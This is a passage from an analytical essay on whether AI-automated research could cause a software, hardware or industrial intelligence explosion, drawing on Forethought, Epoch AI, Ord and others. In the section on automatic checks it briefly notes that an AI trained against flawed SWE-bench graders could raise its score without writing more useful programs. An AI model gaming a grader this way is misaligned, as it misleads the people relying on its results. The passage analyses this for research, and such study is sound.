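One obstacle is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A better test score does not always make a model more useful, and most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last few per cent without damaging other abilities. Another obstacle is that adding agents brings more repetition and waste. Lambert also expects people to keep deciding which projects get compute, but considers this a minor limit, and a company could choose to remove it.

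The essay relies on experience and gives no measurements, so it cannot show how large these losses are. Waste alone would not prevent acceleration, because the idea equation already allows for duplicated work through λ, and r can be above 1 even when λ is low. A stricter limit would be a cap on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that acceleration would then also depend on how quickly better technology raises that cap.

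### Can the human share shrink fast enough?

Research can speed up enormously while people still do some of it. In the table above, a laboratory where AI does 99% of the tasks can produce at most 10,000 times the output of its staff. At σ = 0, the maximum is still 100 times. A shortage of chips could limit research more than a shortage of people well before the last task is automated.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI R&D. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The forecast doesn't require full automation of coding or AI with superhuman research judgement. It supports the claim that human work need not hold research back. But it assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, so it provides little evidence about what software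 could do on fixed hardware.

This reply is weakest in assuming that people can move to whatever work remains. Ten times as many programmers can probably test ten times as many programs, but ten times as many people choosing a research direction are unlikely to choose ten times faster or better. Programmers replaced by AI may also be bad at choosing one. If the last tasks left to people are like this, the real ceiling is well below the one in the table. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices almost instantly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

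The stage of partial automation may also be short. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice the author's earlier estimate. The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that AI research could show diminishing returns right up to full automation and still take off afterwards. If so, a laboratory whose agents keep running out of easy improvements has learned little about what would happen once they could do all of the research.

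## How fast and how far could software progress go on fixed hardware?

Even if software progress accelerates on fixed hardware, how fast and how far it goes depends on how quickly research moves once AI takes it over, how that pace then changes, and how much the software can still improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives ranges for these three quantities and simulates the results, assuming a fixed stock of chips.

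| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up assumes an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that this would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average guess of 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so a fivefold overall speed-up from software alone would require software progress to be ten times as fast. A simple formula gives a software speed-up of 15. If labour and experiments have equal weight, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only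 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The middle value of 8 for the initial speed-up is lower than most of these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easier improvements.

The range for r is the adjusted one for computer vision. It already accounts for the limited weight of labour, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, or less than two of the eleven years, so progress starts to slow long before software reaches its limit.

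### What drives the results

A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, when hardware was growing too. Three such years would raise effective compute about a thousandfold. To achieve that in one year on fixed hardware, software would have to improve six times as fast as before.

The table compares the simulated chances with those from a simpler calculation, which assumes the initial speed-up stays constant and gives the chance that it is large enough. In the simulations, the initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with each doubling in that range equally likely.

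| Progress | Time taken | Speed-up needed | Chance that the initial speed-up is enough | Simulated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 6 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 20 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 18 | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 60 | 0% | 12% |

The guessed initial speed-up would give almost the same one-year results on its own. Slowdowns and ceilings in some simulations seem to roughly cancel out acceleration in others. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results, because no initial speed-up in the range is large enough to produce ten years of progress in four months. The simulations that got there must have accelerated a great deal after AI took over.

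The results also depend on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on research effort. If the elasticity were 0.71 and the two inputs had equal weights, research effort could increase at most 5.7-fold. That is just short of the sixfold speed-up needed to make three years of progress in one, even before allowing for duplicated work.

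Starting the simulation earlier, with AI gradually taking over the research, raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%. But that version also uses a higher range for r and gives software more room to improve before it reaches its limits, because it starts from less advanced software.

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but that thirty times would require a fundamentally new approach to AI. Epoch AI, which has generally been more sceptical of software-only explosions, also considers very rapid improvement after full automation "quite plausible".

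### Why real loops move in steps

These models treat improvement as continuous, so that each small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. But a better algorithm usually has to go into a new model before it can produce better AI researchers, so progress comes in steps that may each take months. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away, where the volume rises in steps because the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap.

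Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, written T_n for the nth trip. If every trip takes at least a month, a laboratory can complete at most 12 in a year. Each may bring an enormous improvement, but a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Ord's theorem states that a singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
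- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the number of generations grows.

Shrinking generation times are not enough to meet the first condition. If generation n takes T_n = 1/n years, the first four generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. A thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit before any given date and there is no singularity. If T_n = 1/2^n years, the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and infinitely many fit into one year. Capability then becomes infinite at the end of that year if it meets the second condition.

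If the time per generation shrinks too slowly, larger improvements can't produce a singularity. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 after the first three generations. The fourth takes it to a number with more than 600 digits, just over two years after the start, yet there is never a singularity. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to capability, there is a singularity, but only after about a hundred years. Whether an equation has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over the next few years.

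The theorem also shows why short doubling times need not lead to a singularity. If each generation takes three months and makes AI eight times as efficient, efficiency doubles every month. The doubling time could keep falling if each generation brought a larger gain than the last, but there would be no singularity as long as each generation still took three months.

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a floor. Growth could still be faster than exponential at the floor if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord considers a constant percentage gain quite plausible, and that would produce four phases:

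1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and capability grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

The third phase could still be extremely fast. If the floor were one month and every generation doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold a year.

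### Could training runs get shorter?

The most obvious limit on how quickly new models can follow one another is training time. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, while one to two years passed between major models, so most of each generation went into other work. Much of that work could speed up once AI did the research, but testing could become slower. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, lists the rising cost of validating new systems among the possible limits on growth. It also notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next generation.

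When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can use the same chips to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much this trade-off slows acceleration. Suppose that software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole cycle of research and training to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which uses up a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

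Retraining slows progress most in the more explosive scenarios. If the pace of research would otherwise double with every doubling of software, the laboratory now needs two doublings each time. In more moderate scenarios, such as the later simulations with their middle values, the pace of research initially takes about 20 software doublings to double, so one more makes little difference. Adding retraining to those simulations changed the results by at most two percentage points.

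Retraining causes longer delays if AI takes over the research suddenly, before laboratories have shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled this case with half the compute going to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months pass before the model reaches a singularity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | Initial training run of 30 days | Initial training run of 100 days |
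|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long. Both calculations behind this range still end in a singularity, which a minimum time between AI generations would prevent. The first allows training runs to shrink indefinitely and the second treats retraining as continuous, so neither estimates how short a useful run could be.

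Faster progress would also give companies a reason to shorten training runs. Algorithms and chips become more outdated the longer a run lasts, so a competitor that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile at recent rates of progress. In this kind of calculation, the best length is one divided by the combined continuous growth rate of software and hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and hardware improves 1.35-fold, the combined rate is about 1.4 a year, which gives 8.6 months. If software progress were eight times as fast and hardware stopped improving, the best length would be about six weeks.

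On fixed hardware, however, cutting a training run from three months to six weeks also halves the computation that goes into the model. Algorithms that help most in large runs would then lose some of their advantage, so the laboratory might need more than a doubling of efficiency to halve its training time without weakening the model.

Researchers can improve a finished model by making it run faster, training it a little further, or building better tools around it. Forethought thinks such changes could allow a very fast explosion without anyone training new models from scratch. Ord is more doubtful, because the fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system. An agent could rewrite its tools in seconds and then use the new tools to rewrite them again, but the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

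### How much room is left?

Forethought estimates the limits of software progress by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate research needs 10^28 calculations to train and, once running, matches a human expert using the same amount of computation, then its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought estimates that the gap is between 100-fold and a millionfold.

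Human learning could be more efficient too. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years. The Chinchilla recipe for neural networks calls for about 20 pieces of data per adjustable number, so by that standard the brain learns from far too little data for its size. Forethought guesses that correcting this would make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. More relevant and better presented material might multiply efficiency by another 10 to 3,000. Further gains could come from escaping the brain's physical constraints, improving its learning method, and letting AI systems share information more directly than people can through language.

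Multiplying these guesses gives room for 4 to 14 further tenfold gains. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16.

This is the weakest of the three inputs. The largest factor comes from applying a rule for neural networks to the brain, which may follow different rules. The total is also far beyond any past gain, since the roughly 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 amounts to fewer than three tenfold gains. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes a starting model that takes ten times as much computation to train, and arrives at about 12 tenfold gains instead of 11, because a less efficient starting model leaves more room for improvement.

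A given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must make the best use of those chips. But progress could stop long before anyone found it. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best program of any other kind on the same hardware. A laboratory that reached the limits of neural networks would need a different method to go further, and the simulations do not include such a change.

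Training data could also limit progress. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts, but AI that surpassed those experts would need better data than people can provide. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this will slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning already lets AI generate data of superhuman quality. That works best where a computer can check the answer. In other subjects, progress could level off much earlier.

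The pace of progress also depends on how returns decline as software approaches the limit. Forethought assumes that r declines steadily, but acknowledges that returns could collapse far from the limit or stay high until software was within a factor of ten of it. If r stayed at 1.2 almost to the limit, progress would keep accelerating for most of the way instead of slowing after the first sixth.

### A large speed-up without an explosion

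AI could transform the pace of research even if the feedback loop never caused acceleration. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year. If software progress became ten times as fast while hardware stayed fixed, each year would bring about five years of ordinary progress, assuming software accounts for half of the total. Only six years separated GPT-2 from OpenAI's o3, a model that can reason through difficult problems in mathematics and programming. At that fivefold pace, a company three months ahead of a competitor would have a lead equal to 15 months of progress today, and safety researchers and governments would have far less time to respond to each advance.

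A steady speed-up would also quickly use up the remaining room for improvement. If algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, a tenfold speed-up would raise it about 59,000-fold a year. At that rate, software would reach its limits in about 15 months if six tenfold gains were left, and in less than three and a half years if sixteen were left.

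## Does AI also need data and trials from the real world?

Estimates of how fast software could improve on fixed hardware mostly assume that a laboratory already has the information it needs. But AI models learn from data, including text, worked examples and practice tasks with checkable results. A data centre full of AI researchers could write better algorithms without learning anything new about patients, customers or machines.

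### How much of software progress is better data?

Forecasters often take AI progress, subtract the effect of extra compute and call the rest "algorithmic". Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the remainder comes from better training data. Millidge mainly compares two language models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3, which have almost the same design and training set-up. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from vast numbers of artificial problems that resemble the tests used to measure performance. Millidge also cites spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge believes came mostly from large AI companies.

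Millidge says this is an impression from experience, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran small experiments that come close to this test, and found that better data brought larger gains than better designs. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

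Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han scored their models mainly on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the Pile's patents and parliamentary debates probably don't help much with those. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from training material that matches the test more closely, and that progress would not carry over to work the test leaves out.

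Dwarkesh Patel adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by questioning a public model but can't see the techniques used to train it, so Patel infers that data matters more than techniques. The short lag is fairly weak evidence for this, because techniques also spread through published research and staff who change jobs. Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, agrees that data is important but doubts that it explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on artificial data and still found very fast progress.

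### Gains that run out and gains that repeat

Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same archive of web pages. Removing junk from that archive improves training, but each piece of junk can be removed only once. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, has a similar limit. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, but imitation alone won't take a model far beyond the best available teacher.

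Developers can keep making new practice tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check picks out the successes, and training makes similar answers more likely. This turns compute into data, but somebody has to build the tasks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes a supplier where one engineer spends about a week on each training environment, which is meant to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Patel estimates that each skill also takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes. If AI could do this work, the supply of tasks could grow with the AI workforce.

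In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two models from scratch without any human material. One model wrote short programs and the other learned to predict their output. Training rewarded the first for programs that built on what the second had recently learned. With more compute, the second model steadily improved at predicting real text, images and music, although it had never trained on any. It improved much more slowly when trained on random programs.

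With this method, a model learns general patterns such as copying and repetition. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish these from "contingent information", the particular facts and symbols of a dataset. A model can learn from invented programs that sequences often repeat, but it can't learn from them what a shop's customers bought last year.

Good data will be harder to make once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply it. Forethought argues that progress could still accelerate, because this would slow every round of improvement by about the same proportion. For example, if each round took 50% longer, rounds of 4, 3 and 2.25 months would become 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, which still get shorter. New techniques pose another problem, since today's models learned about existing ones from many human tutorials and code examples, which won't exist for methods invented by AI. Forethought would be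 surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. Its argument depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If good data got harder to make with every round, the rounds could stop getting shorter.

### When a computer can check the answer

Checking a finished mathematical proof requires no outside information. In autumn 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a system can practise on thousands of problems and learn which methods lead to right answers. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use in creative writing or ethics, where people can't agree on a correct answer.

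In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

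AI research resembles this kind of mathematics in some ways. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Toby Ord's reservation that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI laboratories need this ability less than mathematicians do, because they want methods that train better models, even if no one understands why the methods work. That seems right, but a large training experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so testing a method this way is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

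Automatic checks can also be wrong. Reed cites a finding that on SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI trained to satisfy such a grader could improve its score without writing more useful programs.

### When the answer has to come from outside

Developers can't see how self-driving cars fail until the cars drive in real traffic. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two delays this causes. Developers have to wait for the data, and the public may not want to take part in the test while the system still has faults.

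A company can shorten the first delay by running more cars. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million hours of driving, 1,000 cars driving day and night will meet it about every six weeks, and 10,000 cars about every four days. But a medical trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however many patients it has. AI could choose better drugs to test, or look for an early sign that predicts the result, but researchers would first have to confirm that sign against five-year outcomes. Robots that wear out slowly and companies that take years to reorganize cause the same kind of delay.

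Markets and organizations are also hard to simulate because people react to what others do. Reed gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium. Reed spends the weeks between games working out a strategy, but it tends to fail within minutes of the start. Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some information about what people want does not exist until they make a choice, so no simulation could contain it. This argument applies best to new products and unfamiliar situations, because records of past choices can reveal a good deal about ordinary purchases.

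Slow trials limit a feedback loop only if they are a necessary step in it. If every model needed a six-month field trial before it could help build its successor, the generation time that Ord describes could never fall below six months. Research on algorithms needs no such trial, so it could advance quickly while AI's abilities in medicine or management improved much more slowly.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

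Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by splitting AI capabilities in two. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates if

E = (direct effect of existing algorithms) + (effect through narrow capabilities) > 1

Both effects are elasticities, and their sum, E, is the total strength of the loops. Broad capabilities do not appear in the formula. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a second condition has to hold:

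E + s > 1, where s = d log ε / d log A

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "superelasticity" for s, the percentage by which ε changes when A rises by 1%. If each further 1% rise in A raises broad capabilities by a smaller percentage, perhaps because real-world data is running short, s is negative.

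Suppose E is 1.1, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The table shows how growth rates change after algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times.

| s | E + s | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Doubles | Doubles |
| −0.1 | 1.0 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | Doubles | Halves |

In the last row, ε falls to a quarter of its original value. Algorithms improve twice as fast as they did at the start, but each improvement raises broad capabilities only a quarter as much, so they grow half as fast.

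Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks. It could also cover much of mathematics and programming, and some of the gains might spread to other work. When they treat AI capabilities as a single quantity, they judge the superelasticity to be near zero. But they measure capabilities with an index built from benchmark scores, and benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are easy to score, so the index might not reflect a shortage of real-world data.

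Epoch AI doubts that AI could take over research while remaining narrow. A researcher's job also requires acting independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of long projects, and an AI with those skills could do most other jobs. Forethought in effect replies that AI could match human research output with a different mix of strengths, using speed, knowledge and sheer numbers to make up for learning less efficiently. It could therefore reach that output before it could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as human researchers can.

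### Practice in the world or better learning?

Reed expects AI to become broadly capable only through wide use in the economy. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but few records of anyone doing the work. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. Reed's main evidence is that AI has improved most in fields with plentiful practice material, and that developers still build training environments to address one weakness at a time. Learning a thousand times more efficiently would not help with a task that has no data. Reed calls part of this a guess, since outsiders can't see what data AI companies hold.

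Forethought expects AI researchers to discover methods that learn from far less data, and AI could then use those methods to learn other jobs. People are the best evidence that such methods exist. By Patel's estimate, a person encounters about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models won't close that gap, because by the equations from the Chinchilla study, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to perform equally well.

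There is some evidence that AI can find better training methods. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, had an AI research system compete in BabyLM, a contest to train language models on at most ten million words of text. Its best model scored 42.25 on the public leaderboard, against 41.80 for the best outside entry. This is a success for automated research, but the gain is tiny compared with the gap between models and people. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain, in which a group of models learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. But the group used more compute, which would be scarce if the hardware stayed fixed.

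Learning methods developed on digital tasks may also work elsewhere. Forethought points out that AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, and that the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Reed objects that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which of two methods learns better without a varied set of real problems. Forethought proposes developing methods on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones, such as games, accounting software and government computer systems, with a few physical tasks as a further check. These tests would reveal methods that work only on the tasks used to develop them, but would be less informative about jobs where the result takes years to appear.

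AI would still need some real-world data to learn each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data with a business that could sell the resulting AI to their competitors, but Forethought expects exclusive deals and competition to overcome most refusals. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. This is plausible for work whose results appear within days or weeks. But four months of recordings would not capture a whole five-year project, so AI would learn much less from them about which long projects succeed.

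## How quickly could AI expand chips, power and factories?

If a laboratory's software progress stalled for lack of chips, more chips could speed it up again. The supply of AI computing power already grows much faster than most industries ever have. For hardware to contribute to explosive progress, AI would have to make that supply grow even faster, by speeding up work at the factories, power stations and building sites that people now run.

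### From a chip design to a running data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs a processor and sends the design to a fabrication plant, or fab, where machines print circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it working, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. The finished chips go to a data centre, which needs land, cooling, electricity and permission to build.

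Existing factories can produce a new design fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the processor leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before shipping. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A design that suits existing fabs could therefore add computing power about half a year after production starts.

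Building new capacity takes longer. The first row below comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The others show TSMC's plans as of October 2026, from Zhang's Chinese-language *TSMC earnings call* (2026).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power | About 2 years |
| Adding a fab that uses an existing technology | 15 to 20 months from announcement to planned mass production |
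| Starting a new generation of chip technology | Trial production in 2027, mass production in 2028 |
| Adopting the newest type of lithography machine | 2030 |

Shortages in AI chip production move from one step to another. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Suppliers can relieve some shortages quite fast. TSMC responded to this one by raising its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later.

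Fabs are harder to expand. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to Park (2026), in the Korean-language *TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand*. At that rate, it doubles roughly once a decade. AI chip production has been able to grow much faster partly because it started as a small share of advanced production. From a 12% share, it could grow about eightfold without any new fabs by displacing every phone and computer processor.

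That slack is already shrinking. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June 2026 that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, with manufacturing equipment also scarce. TSMC is working on about 25 construction projects and plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced chips, so its advanced production should grow faster than the historical average for all its fabs.

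### How much of the growth is just spending?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Its October estimate is lower, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. The earlier figure includes the boom of 2023, when sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

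Both estimates track the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which grows when buyers spend more or when each dollar buys more performance. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the remaining 1.7-fold comes from spending. Spending then accounts for a little over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or about two thirds if growth is 3.3-fold.

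The balance between growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar changes a lot from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. In 2024, spending tripled while performance per dollar rose by only 23%. In 2025, spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

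AI spending can't keep growing at its current pace for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. If AI spending grew at that rate while the world economy barely grew, it would reach about 8% of world output after four years and 14% after five.

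If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold would still rise by about half each year because each dollar would buy more. The leading laboratories also have some room to grow faster than the total supply, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years.

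### Three types of intelligence explosion

In Forethought's typology, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill define three types of explosion by how much of this chain AI has to take over. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion adds the design of chips and of the machines that make them. A "full-stack" explosion adds all the physical work, from mining to running the fabs.

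| Type | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (months) | About 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Bringing new technology into fabs and making a stock of chips (many months) | About 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Building new fabs (years) | About 90% | 10^23-fold, or 10^32-fold with all the sun's energy |

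The chances are rough judgements of whether progress would speed up after full automation, not how soon it would. They leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The full-stack explosion is the most likely but would take the longest to start.

For chip technology, Forethought relies mainly on the historical record, in which each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would add thinking but not laboratories or test equipment, so we should expect fewer than five doublings. If thinking had a weight of one third in hardware research, the figure would fall to about 1.7, still above the threshold of 1. The weight would fall further as thinking became abundant, for the same reason that a shortage of experiments can hold back software. Forethought gives this loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own.

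The case for chip production is simpler. Doubling the number of robots and factories doubles how many more they can build, so growth is exponential. Any improvement in the robots then raises the growth rate. Scarce minerals would lower it, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. Forethought puts the chance that this feedback loop leads to accelerating growth at about 80%. The argument is sound once machines can do every job in the chain, but until then output also depends on the number of human workers, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

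Hardware could also improve a great deal. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with the present kind of technology, and a million times better if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Even without better chips, factories could make about 100,000 times as much computing power as now using energy captured on Earth. Together, the million-fold and 100,000-fold gains would multiply computing power by 10^11. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, that would take about 28 years, so delays and costs are likely to matter long before physical limits do.

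Slow factories are less of an obstacle if software improves a great deal first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and hardware then limits progress. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI is so good at engineering that it shortens the delays in chip design and construction before the software gains run out.

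### Could physical production double every year?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument from chips to the whole of industry in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect three stages:

1. People do the physical work under AI direction, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the people. With current physical technology, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year.
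3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale up, and could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The second stage would speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the doubling time started at a year, it would take between nine months and three and a half years to fall to six months.

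A separate calculation supports the yearly doubling. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another and what equipment and buildings they hold. Binder then applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output was reinvested. Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months.

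Today's economy can't grow like that because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories. It also consumes about four fifths of what it makes and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the labour shortage, and they need not be expensive. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour.

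Growth would be much slower at first than later, because few of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects total production to take several years to double even after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

A yearly doubling looks possible for one industry but would be unprecedented for a whole economy. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling output every year. They converted car plants and drew workers from other jobs, and the American economy as a whole less than doubled over the same period. China's economy, at its fastest, took about seven years to double. The tenfold rise in the first stage is therefore the hardest figure to believe, because people would still be doing the physical work.

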